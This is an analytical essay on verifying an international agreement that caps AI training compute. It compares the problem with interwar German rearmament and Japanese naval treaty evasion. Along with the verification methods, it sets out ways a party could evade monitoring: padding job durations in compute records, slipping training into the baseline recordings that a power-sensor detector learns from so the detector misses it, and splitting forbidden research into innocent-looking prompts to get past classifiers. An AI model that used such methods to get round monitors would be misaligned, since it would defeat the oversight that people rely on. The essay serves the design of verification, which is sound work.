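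A cheating government has less control over a foreign seller's books than over its own. Germany could falsify its own budget, and its arms makers were German companies that were in on the secret. Most countries that want AI chips today must buy them from a few foreign firms. Tax authorities and shareholders' auditors already examine those firms' accounts. A buyer can disguise the payment as spending on something else, but the chip maker will still record the sale. The exception would be a country that makes its own chips, because its government could influence both the buyer's and the seller's books.

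## Officers, engineers and designs kept for later

The submarine designers in The Hague were part of a wider effort to preserve German military skill. The Treaty of Versailles took away weapons and closed factories, but Germany still had thousands of officers and engineers who knew how to plan a war or design a gun. The army gave many of them work that would be useful once it could expand. A limit on AI chips would also leave experts in place, along with their methods and the models they had already trained.

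### The General Staff under another name

In January 1919 Marshal Foch told the Allies that German military power depended on the size of the army, its weapons and its General Staff. After the treaty abolished the Great General Staff, the army moved much of the staff's work to the Truppenamt (Troop Office), a new office in the Defence Ministry with sections for home defence, organisation, statistics and training. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study, the office also hid a small air force section, which grew from three men to fifteen after the French occupied the Ruhr.

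In May 1925 the Allies complained that the Truppenamt was the General Staff in disguise. The historian Harold Gordon thinks it was both legal and necessary. The treaty named only the "Great General Staff" and did not mention the operational staff that even an army of 100,000 men needs to organise its training and plan the defence of the frontier.

The office's plans would have been better evidence of a violation than its name, because an inspector who found them would not have had to argue about what counted as a general staff. From 1925 to 1932 the army based its mobilisation plans on 21 divisions, or about 300,000 men, three times the treaty limit.

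In about 1930 General Milne, the head of the British army, reported that British intelligence had found an entry for a "Generalstab" (general staff) in the German Defence Ministry's telephone directory. The entry listed a chief and four sections. The official army list covered every part of the ministry except this one. Milne did not consider the evidence conclusive, but he had little doubt that at least the nucleus of the old staff had re-formed.

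### An army of future leaders

Hans von Seeckt, the army's commander until 1926, wanted his 100,000 men to be a *Führerheer*, an army of leaders who could each take a higher post when the force grew. Some writers claim that 40,000 of them were non-commissioned officers (NCOs), such as sergeants and corporals. If so, NCOs made up 40 per cent of the army, against about 6 per cent in the imperial army of 1914. At the 1914 ratio, that many NCOs would have been enough for an army of about 670,000. In March 1926 the Allies limited NCOs to a quarter of the enlisted men, still enough for an army of about 400,000.

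The army also passed extra men through its ranks. In 1925 the Control Commission estimated that early discharges had reached a quarter of the army's strength, though the treaty allowed only a twentieth each year. The British military attaché in Berlin thought that about 7,000 men had received training beyond the legal limits in 1929.

Soldiers practised with imitations of the weapons they could not have. In a 1932 report, the same attaché, Colonel Marshall-Cornwall, described an anti-tank gun with a wooden barrel but a steel carriage, shield and sights. He wrote that the army could arm every unit within hours if it had real barrels in store.

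The Defence Ministry made its officer lists secret in the same year, probably because it was preparing to expand. In late 1932 it ordered every infantry company to add about 20 men from the following April. A foreign attaché who compared one year's list with the next could have noticed new posts, or officers who disappeared for a season to train at Lipetsk or Kama. The telephone directory had already shown how much a careful reader could learn from such lists. Making the lists secret was suspicious in itself, but it kept outsiders from counting the officers.

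### Designs without factories

Article 168 of the treaty ordered Germany to close every unapproved establishment that made, stored or designed arms. German officials argued that private firms working abroad did not break the letter of this rule, although the armed forces paid for much of the work.

In 1928 the army paid Krupp, Daimler and Rheinmetall to design and build two light tanks each. About eighteen months later it asked them for a heavier model with a 7.5-centimetre gun. In 1942 Gustav Krupp boasted that his firm had worked out nearly all the basic principles of tank armament and turret design by 1926. He was speaking in wartime and had reason to exaggerate. But the firm does seem to have tested at least eight new artillery prototypes, some of them at Bofors, a Swedish arms maker it controlled from 1925 to 1935.

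All this produced very few weapons. A secret survey in 1928 found only three unauthorised firms making guns and ammunition. In 1931 the army had ten operational tanks and 70 aircraft, and in March 1933 it reported having enough ammunition for fourteen days of war with Poland.

The designs were ready when the money came. Krupp delivered its first five production tanks in August 1933 and another 100 in 1934. German aircraft production rose from 30 a month in 1933 to 425 a month in 1936.

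### How much the covert years mattered

Historians disagree about how much Hitler owed to this preparation. Ian Johnson argues in War on the Rocks that without the technical results of cooperation with the Soviet Union, Hitler "would have been unable to launch his wars of conquest". He writes that by 1933 German companies were ready to mass-produce aircraft, tanks and submarines developed from prototypes they had secretly tested. Western leaders who had missed this work underestimated German technology in the crises of the late 1930s.

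Tanner says it is debatable how much the violations of the 1920s affected German strength in the late 1930s. He thinks historians have exaggerated the importance of the cadre army, a small force of leaders meant to expand into a large army. Even if Germany had mobilised every man it had illegally trained, it would not have matched France's active forces alone, and it had no heavy weapons. He considers the forbidden research, development and testing more serious.

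Johnson and Tanner therefore disagree less than they seem to, because Johnson's case is mainly about the machines, while Tanner mainly has doubts about the personnel.

The evidence on the men favours Tanner. In late 1933 Hitler decided to treble the army to 300,000, and the expansion took about eighteen months because arms and equipment were short. Trained staff officers were also extremely scarce, even though the Truppenamt had spent over a decade preserving their skills. The 4,000 officers allowed by the treaty were one for every 25 men, but would have been only one for every 140 in the army of 550,000 that Hitler announced in March 1935.

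Johnson's case is stronger on the machines, though "unable" probably goes too far. Krupp took about five years to get from its 1928 tank contract to its first deliveries. Starting in 1933 at the same pace, it would have delivered its first tanks in 1938, a year before the war, and with Hitler's budgets it would surely have worked faster. The covert research probably affected when Germany could fight a modern war more than whether it could.

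### What a limit on chips leaves in place

A developer that stopped training large models under an AI agreement would still have its researchers and its training code. It could go on testing new methods in small runs, which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues does not restrict below 10^22 FLOP. By the time it broke the agreement, it could have everything ready for a forbidden run except the computation itself. The developer would also have an advantage over Germany, because its chips would already be running in declared data centres, whereas Germany had to manufacture its tanks.

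Finished models would also remain, since the draft lets people keep using them. One is gpt-oss-120B, whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate its training compute at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the draft's ceiling. Inspectors can't recall every copy, because the weights are already public and would fit on a portable drive, taking up about 240 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

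A government can still protect weights that nobody has published. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping them in a closely monitored data centre secure enough to stop them leaving. This would not help if the model had already been stolen. Scher and colleagues conclude that a limit has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would also have to control inference, which would need more invasive checks.

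An old model can also help train a new one through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger model's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities and used 3 per cent of its training compute. If an agreement counted only the smaller model's compute, a developer could transfer much of a forbidden model's ability to a new model in a permitted run. The rules could count the larger model's compute too. For runs above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors reviewing the training data could look for text written by another model, though a developer could try to disguise it.

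### How better methods weaken a fixed limit

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose an ability takes C0 operations today and training becomes g times more efficient each year. After t years the ability takes

C(t) = C0 / g^t

*The least understood driver of AI progress* (Anson Ho, Epoch AI, February 2026) contains the newest estimate of g meant to cover all stages of training. Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

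Suppose an ability needs 10^26 FLOP of training compute on the day an agreement starts, which is two and a half times what Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B and 100 times the draft's ceiling. If g is 10, the ability needs 10^25 FLOP after one year and 10^24 after two, so a developer could then produce it without exceeding the ceiling. About eight months later, a cluster of 16 H100s, too small for the register, could produce it in a year running at 40 per cent of full speed.

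| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Computation needed after one year | Time until the ability fits under 10^24 FLOP | Time until 16 H100s could produce it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 × 10^25 | 6.6 years | 9 years |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 10 | 10^25 | 2 years | 2.7 years |
| 50 | 2 × 10^24 | 14 months | 19 months |

The draft assumes a threefold gain each year, a figure from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the study's central result as the necessary computation halving every 8.4 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

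Other estimates lie well outside that range. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its figure by tracking the least training compute yet used to reach each level of ability. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds progress of only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size are held fixed. Much of the gap may come from what each method counts. Ho thinks most of the improvement comes from better data, which Gundlach's figure leaves out. All the broad estimates rest on a few models whose training compute outsiders can work out, so a treaty should not depend on any single estimate.

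Ho's tenfold figure is easy to confuse with estimates of how fast the price of a given benchmark score is falling, but using those estimates in the formula would be a mistake. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites falls of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. These estimates track the price of running a model, which also drops when chips get cheaper or companies charge less. Developers can also lower it by training more, though by one estimate a tenfold saving in inference takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices for a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, and attributed only about threefold of that to better algorithms.

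A ceiling on computation might itself slow the gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer training methods at different scales. In very small runs of about 10^15 FLOP, all the innovations it tested together made training only about eight times more efficient, whereas an earlier estimate for the whole field over a decade was 22,000-fold. Most of the gain it measured came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. Developers who could not build larger models would miss some of these gains and would also find it harder to test ideas. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

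So g would probably be lower under an agreement than it is now, but nobody knows by how much. The paper's experiments went only up to 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the draft's ceiling. Better data might also keep helping at any scale.

Even a perfectly enforced ceiling on computation would stop only part of the progress in AI. The computation used for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. With a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, the effect is like having 50 times as much computation each year. A ceiling would remove the fivefold growth but leave whatever remains of the tenfold efficiency gain.

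### Breakout time

Better methods also shorten breakout time. If a party expels the inspectors and starts a forbidden run, the run takes C(t) divided by the combined useful speed of the party's chips. A data centre with 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent of full speed needs about nine and a half months to perform 10^26 operations. If g is 10, the same chips could produce the same ability in 29 days a year later, and in three days a year after that.

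Other governments would have far less time to respond to a breach of AI limits than they had to respond to German rearmament in the 1930s. Even after years of secret preparation, the German army needed about eighteen months to reach 300,000 men because it had to equip and train them. A party that had secretly kept the weights of a forbidden model would only need to load the file.

Secret research would make breakout time hard to estimate. Each side would estimate the other's breakout time from published methods, so a party that had secretly found a tenfold improvement could break out in a tenth of the time its rivals expected. Those rivals would be repeating the mistake that Johnson attributes to Western leaders, who judged Germany without knowing what it had tested.

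The draft's hardware controls are meant to lengthen breakout time. Its governing council could cap annual production of AI chips so that no party could stockpile them before leaving. Keeping chips at declared sites would also help, because other parties could monitor them and disable them if necessary. But if g were 10, the parties would have to cut their working chips by nine-tenths every year to keep the breakout time for a given ability constant, which no government is likely to accept for long.

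### Lowering the limit over time

The parties could lower the ceiling as methods improve, and *The Closing Window* argues that they would have to. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold each year (g = 10), holding ability constant would require lowering the draft's ceiling from 10^24 FLOP to 10^23 after one year and to 10^22 after two. The draft now lets anyone train below 10^22 FLOP without asking.

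The registration threshold for clusters would also have to fall within a year, from 16 H100s to about five if g were 3, and to fewer than two if g were 10. Inspectors would soon have to check university departments and small companies, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines, and add that it would be morally undesirable to try.

Each reduction would also need the consent of both the United States and China, which hold vetoes under the draft, and both would face companies asking for an exception. In 1938 the naval powers raised their limit on the size of a battleship because of Japan. The agreement could instead include a yearly reduction that takes effect unless both governments vote to stop it, so that either government's veto would protect the limit. The parties would still have to choose the size of the reduction without knowing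 g, and if they guessed 3 and it was actually 10, the limit would weaken more than threefold each year.

### Restricting research

Slowing the research would make a fixed limit last longer. If controls cut g from 10 to 2, the ability in the worked example would take 6.6 years instead of two to fit under the limit. Controls could therefore be worth having even if some researchers evaded them.

The draft would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across hidden sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international office would decide which restricted projects could continue under supervision and which had to stop. Research on uses such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general ability.

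That exception would recreate the dispute over the Truppenamt. A company building medical AI needs people who can train models, just as any army needs staff officers. A government could send its best researchers to a hospital project and let them improve general methods there. An honest team might also discover such a method by accident, so the draft provides a secure channel for reporting it. Inspectors would learn more from a laboratory's work than from its name, as the Allies would have from the Truppenamt's mobilisation plans.

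The draft gives inspectors one good way to detect forbidden research. Developers running permitted training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only approved methods, so an unfamiliar algorithm in their code would be evidence of such research. But a government could keep a discovery out of every declared run until it was ready to break the limits.

Even without deliberate cheating, a single discovery can quickly make limits on AI out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of progress at the rate they assume. If researchers found something similar, the parties might have little warning.

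The draft cites several American precedents for keeping research secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even someone outside government. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. Until 1996 the United States also controlled strong encryption as if it were a weapon. Encryption is the closer parallel to AI, because it too consists of software and mathematics that many private companies want to use. It is also the less encouraging precedent for anyone who hopes to contain a method.

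Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea", and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor training. They reply that superintelligence would concentrate far more power in far fewer hands, and that narrow rules and international oversight could limit the abuse. This is persuasive only to readers who already think superintelligence is a near and serious danger, because the loss of scientific freedom is certain and other readers doubt the harm it is meant to prevent.

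### Interviewing and tracking staff

The draft also provides for monitoring researchers directly. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Wider definitions quickly cover too many people to manage, since about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and millions have at least basic technical knowledge.

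American and Chinese officials would interview people who had done restricted research or worked in related fields, and inspectors would monitor where those people worked. Auditors from both countries would work inside high-risk organisations, including former AI laboratories. A researcher's home government could send an observer to an interview. This might prevent bullying or spying by the foreign officials, but few people would admit to a secret project in front of their own government. Employment records might reveal more, particularly if several specialists left their jobs around the same time and none could say where they now worked.

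The estimate of 5,000 relies partly on the names that companies publish with their models. OpenAI credited 470 contributors to GPT-5, and Google listed 1,135 for Gemini 1.5. These lists are AI's closest equivalent to the German officer lists, and a company can stop publishing them just as easily. Scher and colleagues found that Anthropic and xAI did not give enough detail to count their contributors. An agreement should therefore require each party to submit a confidential staff list at the start, while former colleagues and old publications can still help inspectors check it.

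Governments could also pay AI researchers to do other work. In 1994 several governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, so that they would be less tempted to sell their skills. For AI, paying all 5,000 technical staff a million dollars a year each would cost $5 billion, which is a lot for a research programme but much less than the industry spends on data centres. The payments would not stop a government from using its own experts to cheat, but they would leave fewer unemployed specialists for others to recruit.

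Small projects would be the hardest to catch. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret effort, but that a few researchers with ordinary computers could develop an entirely different approach to AI without being detected.

Tracking people will also reveal less as AI systems take over more of the research. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a sign of this at OpenAI. Contributors to OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later. If models can do the research, a government could run a forbidden project as inference in a declared data centre, with hardly any staff to interview. Inspectors would then have to find out what the models were working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting that someone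 is training a new model.

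## Airliners and auxiliary ships built for conversion

A country with experts and designs still needs machines, and it can get them quickly by converting ones it already owns legally. Germany placed military pilots in an airline and put passenger seats in a bomber. Japan built naval tenders that shipyards could turn into aircraft carriers, and cruisers that could take bigger guns. A data centre used to answer customers' questions can be converted in the same way, because its chips can also train a model.

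### Civil aviation as cover

The Allies saw the risk as early as 1919, when a speaker at the Paris Peace Conference pointed out that German companies were buying up old army aeroplanes and that the government was heavily subsidising civil aviation. He warned that Germany might be building a strong offensive force under cover of this civil activity, according to minutes published by the US State Department.

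Because the Treaty of Versailles allowed Germany a civil aircraft industry, the Allies needed a way to tell civil aircraft from military ones. In March 1922 France and Britain agreed on a technical definition. *German Aircraft*, a press report from that month, describes limits on weight, dimensions, speed and engine power. From 5 May Germany could make and export aircraft within the limits. Any aircraft that exceeded them counted as military, and Germany had to destroy it.

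An inspector could check such limits with scales, a tape measure and a test flight. But airliners everywhere were getting bigger and faster, so a fixed limit held German airlines back a little more each year. Germany argued that it should not lose the benefits of using aircraft for mail, advertising and sport, and the Allies conceded in stages.

Pilots were harder to classify as civil or military than aircraft were. A Commercial Flying School opened publicly in 1922 and trained pilots who later joined Lufthansa, the state-owned airline founded in 1926. The army's secret aviation staff, which called itself an inspectorate of weapons schools, placed 120 former army and navy pilots in Lufthansa and in several "advertising squadrons" under false job descriptions. New pilots learned to fly at the school, and the army then sent some of them to Lipetsk for combat training.

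Germany did part of this openly. In April 1926 it was asking the Allies to change their rules so that former air force officers could work in commercial aviation, according to the New Zealand Times' *Air Services in Europe* (1926). Hiring a former fighter pilot to fly passengers was harmless in itself, but keeping him in practice for a future air force broke the treaty. The two differed in what the army intended and in what the pilot did outside his scheduled flights.

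### The Paris Air Agreement

The Allies and Germany reached the Paris Air Agreement on 22 May 1926. Its text, in the League of Nations (1926) treaty series, is much narrower than accounts of German rearmament often suggest when they describe it as permission to build high-performance aircraft.

The agreement replaced the earlier technical limits with a ban on aircraft that had armour or were "equipped to receive" guns, bombs, torpedoes or the sights for them. An aircraft that performed like a modern fighter needed a special licence, which the German government could grant only for international races, official record attempts and preparation for them. Germany could have no more such aircraft than other European countries used for the same purposes, and only as many pilots for them as the races required.

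Soldiers and sailors could not fly, with small exceptions. Up to 36 could learn or fly privately at their own expense, with no more than six new permits a year. Another 36 who already had licences could keep flying. Fifty police officers could train as pilots to supervise commercial aviation. The agreement also banned pilotless aircraft and subsidies for amateur flying.

Germany had to keep up-to-date registers of its aircraft factories, aircraft, engines, pilots, airlines and private owners. These registers were close to the baseline declaration that the Control Commission never got. But the German government kept the registers, issued the licences and punished offenders, with a maximum penalty of 10,000 marks and three months in prison. The Allies withdrew their air inspectors once the new rules were in force. The League could consult the registers, but only its Council could order an investigation,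 and the Council never ordered one.

Someone with the pilots' register and a wartime list of air force officers could have found the 120 men, but this would have proved little, since airlines in many countries hired wartime pilots. Comparing the number of pilots with the number of scheduled flights, or looking for pilots who were absent every summer, would have been more useful.

Germany used the racing exception to develop military aircraft. The army tested aircraft based on competition designs, at Lipetsk and elsewhere. It was lawful to build a racer under licence but not to develop it for the army.

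### The Heinkel 111

The Heinkel 111 first flew in February 1935, a few weeks before Hitler announced the Luftwaffe. Lufthansa flew a version with ten passenger seats and a smoking lounge in the middle of the fuselage. The designers put the lounge there to leave room for a bomb bay, and the bomber version soon went into mass production.

Whether the airliner broke the 1926 agreement depends on the words "equipped to receive". Germany could have argued that the lounge was only a passenger room in an unusual position, since it contained armchairs and no bomb racks. The bomber plainly broke the Treaty of Versailles, which was still in force, but by then Germany had openly rejected the military clauses and no longer needed to claim that it was complying.

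An engineer allowed to walk through the airliner would probably have been suspicious. Bombs have to hang near an aircraft's centre of gravity, or it will pitch up or down when the crew drops them, and the lounge was in the right place for them, between the main supports of the wings. The airliner also had only ten seats. The older Junkers 52 carried 17 people, so an airline that needed to make a profit would have had little reason to choose the powerful new aircraft. These signs would not have proved a violation, but they would have justified asking Heinkel for the drawings.

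After 1935 Germany began to exaggerate its air strength. It repainted Junkers 52 transports to look like new aircraft with bomb bays and flew them in mass displays alongside fighters that did not yet have suitable weapons. British analysts, who had accepted low estimates for years, came to accept inflated ones within months. Convertible equipment makes both mistakes easy, because an observer has to guess how much of it the owner has converted.

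### Tenders that became carriers

The naval treaties allowed Japan 81,000 tons of aircraft carriers, and two large ships, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, officially took up about two-thirds of that. The Japanese navy therefore designed several auxiliaries, support ships that supply submarines or carry seaplanes, so that a shipyard could later add flight decks.

The 1930 treaty exempted auxiliaries from the tonnage caps only if they met certain design rules. Among other things, an exempt ship could not have armour, torpedo tubes or a gun above 6.1 inches, or be designed for more than 20 knots. It could not have equipment for landing aircraft, and if it could launch them, it could operate no more than three. Japan was free to build a tender that met these rules and to plan its conversion. If Japan had fitted the flight deck while the treaty was in force, the ship would have become a carrier and counted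 against Japan's 81,000-ton carrier limit.

Japan's obligations under the Washington and 1930 London treaties ended on 31 December 1936, and it began all the conversions after that.

| Original ship | Carrier | First role | Conversion | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Takasaki* | *Zuihō* | Submarine tender, never finished as one | January to December 1940 | About 12 months |
| *Tsurugisaki* | *Shōhō* | Submarine tender from 1939 | Finished around the end of 1941 | About a year |
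| *Taigei* | *Ryūhō* | Submarine tender from 1934 | December 1941 to November 1942 | About 11 months |
| *Chitose* and *Chiyoda* | Same names | Seaplane tenders from 1938 | 1943 | Most of a year |

The navy had expected to convert *Taigei* in about three months, but the work took a year. The yard had to replace her diesel engines, and an American bomb hit her in dry dock in April 1942. Even so, the conversion took much less time than the three or four years a new carrier usually took.

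In 1939 Japan also began building two fast liners, *Kashiwara Maru* and *Izumo Maru*, designed for conversion into aircraft carriers. The navy paid about 60 per cent of the cost. The ships had strong main decks, extra height between decks and extra fuel capacity, and they entered service in 1942 as the carriers *Jun'yō* and *Hiyō*. The Washington Treaty had banned peacetime preparations to arm merchant ships, apart from stiffening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches. If the treaty had still bound Japan, the liners would at least have raised a serious dispute over that rule.

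These features were built into the ships, so an inspector could have found them during construction. The best signs would have been engines more powerful than a tender needed, large empty spaces below a long flat deck, and lifts wider than stores required. But the naval treaties did not provide for inspectors, and a foreign attaché on the quay could see only the outside.

### The *Mogami* class

The London Treaty of 1930 limited Japan to 12 heavy cruisers, as Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) notes. Japan already had eight in service and four under construction, so it could not start any more. It still had tonnage left for light cruisers, whose guns could not exceed 6.1 inches. The four *Mogami*-class ships, which entered service between 1935 and 1937, each carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five triple turrets.

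In 1939 and 1940 the navy replaced each ship's triple turrets with five twin turrets, carrying ten 8-inch guns in all. Each ship had fewer guns, but a full salvo weighed about 50 per cent more. Two later cruisers, *Tone* and *Chikuma*, began as light cruisers but entered service with 8-inch guns. These two and the four converted ships raised Japan's total from 12 heavy cruisers to 18. The navy mounted some of the old triple turrets on the battleships *Yamato* and *Musashi*.

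Changing the guns broke no treaty, because the limits had lapsed more than two years earlier. While the limits were in force, the ships had breached them by being too heavy.

Historians generally think the designers planned the change from the beginning. People often cite as evidence that the rings on which the turrets turned were reportedly the right size for 8-inch mounts. That claim appears in a reader's comment below Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), which is weak support for an exact measurement. Japan's quick refit of all four ships is better evidence that the hulls had been ready for it.

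An inspector on board could have measured the rings and checked whether the ammunition hoists and the steel under the turrets were stronger than 6.1-inch guns needed. Japan, like other navies, would have objected that such an inspection revealed how it built its ships.

### How much inference capacity could switch

Converting a data centre from inference to training needs much less work than converting a ship. The operator stops serving customers, loads different software and starts the run. If fast cables already join the chips, this may take only hours.

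Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.74 million H100s in December 2025. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between inference and research, which includes training. Half of the December total is 870,000 chips. Working together at 40 per cent of full speed, they would perform 10^24 operations, the ceiling in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, in about 48 minutes. The chips are spread across many sites and could not act as one machine, but one per cent of them, about 8,700, would fit in a single data centre and reach the ceiling in less than three and a half days.

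The stock of chips that could be converted from running AI models to training them is growing fast. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as fast as raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. The 2.6-fold figure is the better guide to what a cheat could gain, because training processes a lot of text at once and depends more on raw arithmetic than running a model does. A running model writes its answer one word at a time, and its chips spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory, so newer chips with faster memory serve many more users. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes this difference and estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year.

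The same article suggests that demand is growing even faster, roughly tenfold a year. If so, a developer that moved a large share of its chips to secret training would have to turn customers away or slow the service. Outsiders could notice that, but they probably wouldn't notice if it moved only one per cent.

### Checking the records

To catch a switch, inspectors need workload verification. They would first have the operator record every job its chips run, including the time, the number of chips, and a digital fingerprint of the model, code and data. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the original. The inspectors would then add up the chip-hours and compare the total with what the site could have supplied, which Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". The operator passes if the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

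This works better when the ceiling on training compute is higher. A site with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 of them, or 0.8 per cent, so to rule one out, inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the site's chip-hours. With a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, a forbidden run would take about 80 per cent of the year's chip-hours, and much rougher records would be enough.

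The inspectors would then test the records by picking entries at random, re-running those jobs in a data centre that both sides trust, and comparing the results. If 0.8 per cent of the recorded chip-hours were false, re-running 375 chosen at random would catch at least one false entry about 95 per cent of the time. This takes little computing, but the operator has to keep the models and inputs, and the results have to be repeatable. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different answers, so Baker and colleagues include ways to control this in their plans.

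An operator could also describe a real job truthfully but exaggerate how long it took. A re-run would reproduce the reported result, and the operator could use the extra minutes for training. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors estimate how fast each job should run on the site's hardware. I doubt anyone can predict this to within one per cent across thousands of different jobs, so accounting alone seems too coarse to enforce the draft's low ceiling.

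### Watching the network and the power supply

Training across many chips needs far more communication than serving text does, so inspectors could restrict training by limiting the physical connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips. Chips inside a pod could exchange data at full speed, but each pod's link to the outside would be slow. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let its technical body impose such limits and also cap the speed of the chips or their memory.

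Epoch AI's figures show how slow the link could be. It estimates that a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips can write about 400,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At four bytes per token, that is only about 13 megabits a second of outgoing text. A rack helping to train a model with 405 billion parameters would have to send out about 810 gigabytes each time it shared its adjustments, which would take almost six days at that speed.

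A developer could compress the adjustments or share them less often. Sites that serve images or video would need faster links, which would make cheating easier. The limit also doesn't restrict training inside a single pod. A pod of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months, though it would need about 600 years to reach 10^27.

Inspectors could also record the data passing through the cables. Baker and colleagues propose devices that intercept data between chips and compare it with the declared work. Both sides would have to trust these devices, which is difficult when each suspects the other of hiding something in the electronics. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method intended to remove that requirement for traffic entering and leaving a cluster. It leaves open how to decide whether the declared work is allowed.

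Measuring a chip's power use is one way to check its workload from outside. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current sensor to the supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He trained a detector only on permitted work (inference and idle time) so that it would flag anything else, then hid short bursts of training among periods of inference. The detector caught all 188 bursts he scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

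Earlier detectors learned from examples of training. Kimpson reports that they were 97 or 98 per cent accurate in ordinary tests, but that detection fell as low as 43 per cent against some disguises that were not in those examples.

His own method depends on honest recordings of the permitted work. When he mixed a minute and a half of training into the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training, which ran beside inference as a second program. False alarms did not increase, so the inspectors would have had no warning. A test with openly declared training would not have revealed the fault either, because the detector still caught the declared training.

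The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. No operator adjusted its disguise to beat the detector. At the same false alarm rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could reduce that number by looking for alarms on many chips at once, since a large training run would trigger them across whole racks.

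### Readiness and secrecy

Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the verification approaches they examined needed years of development. One of the more promising is a secure processor beside each AI chip, which would compare the chip's memory with the declared job. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the technical checks until research makes substantial progress, but that whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner.

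Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, look at simpler methods that governments could introduce within about a year, including checks on whether buyers use chips for prohibited purposes. The US export bureau, the exporters or accredited auditors could carry them out. Avellar and Grunewald designed the methods for export controls but suggest that they could also help to monitor an international agreement.

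Protecting secrets may be harder than the engineering. Re-running a job means handing over the model and code, which Scher and Thiergart suggest a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. The trusted data centre is supposed to solve this by reporting only whether a job matched its record. But the two sides would first have to agree on the centre's chips, software and guards, and each would fear that the centre contained a hidden way to copy its files.

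Network limits and power sensors reveal much less, but they do not remove the problem entirely, because someone has to check that the operator is not training while inspectors record its normal power use. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code at that stage. A party might accept one supervised session more readily than permanent access, though inspectors would need another session whenever the party's permitted work changed.

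### Approved models put to other uses

A company can also keep its chips on inference and change what the model is used for. Suppose regulators approve a model for answering medical questions, and the company's staff use it to design better training methods. The chips still run the approved model, so power readings and network traffic may look much the same. Lufthansa's pilots posed a similar problem, because they were licensed pilots whether they flew passengers or trained for war.

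Use of AI inside AI companies is already large. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. No law forbids this use, but a limit on AI research done by AI systems would have to cover it.

Confirming that a company runs the same model that evaluators tested would help only a little, because the model's fingerprint would match whether it was advising a doctor or writing training code. Scher and Thiergart describe ways to do this check, for example inside a protected part of the chip.

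Inspectors would therefore have to examine what people ask the model and what it does. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes running automatic classifiers over all prompts, tool use and outputs to detect restricted research. This raises a worse secrecy problem than the power sensors do, since the prompts contain customers' private information as well as company secrets. A classifier could report only suspicious cases, but it would still have to scan everything. A researcher could also split a forbidden project into questions that each look innocent.

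It would also have to cover nearly every site, because inference needs few chips. Epoch AI reports that in one month Meta's employees each used about a million output tokens a day. By its estimates, one rack of 72 chips running a trillion-parameter model on fairly long requests could serve about 10,000 people at that rate. A company that kept a single rack off the register could therefore give a large research staff all the AI help it wanted.

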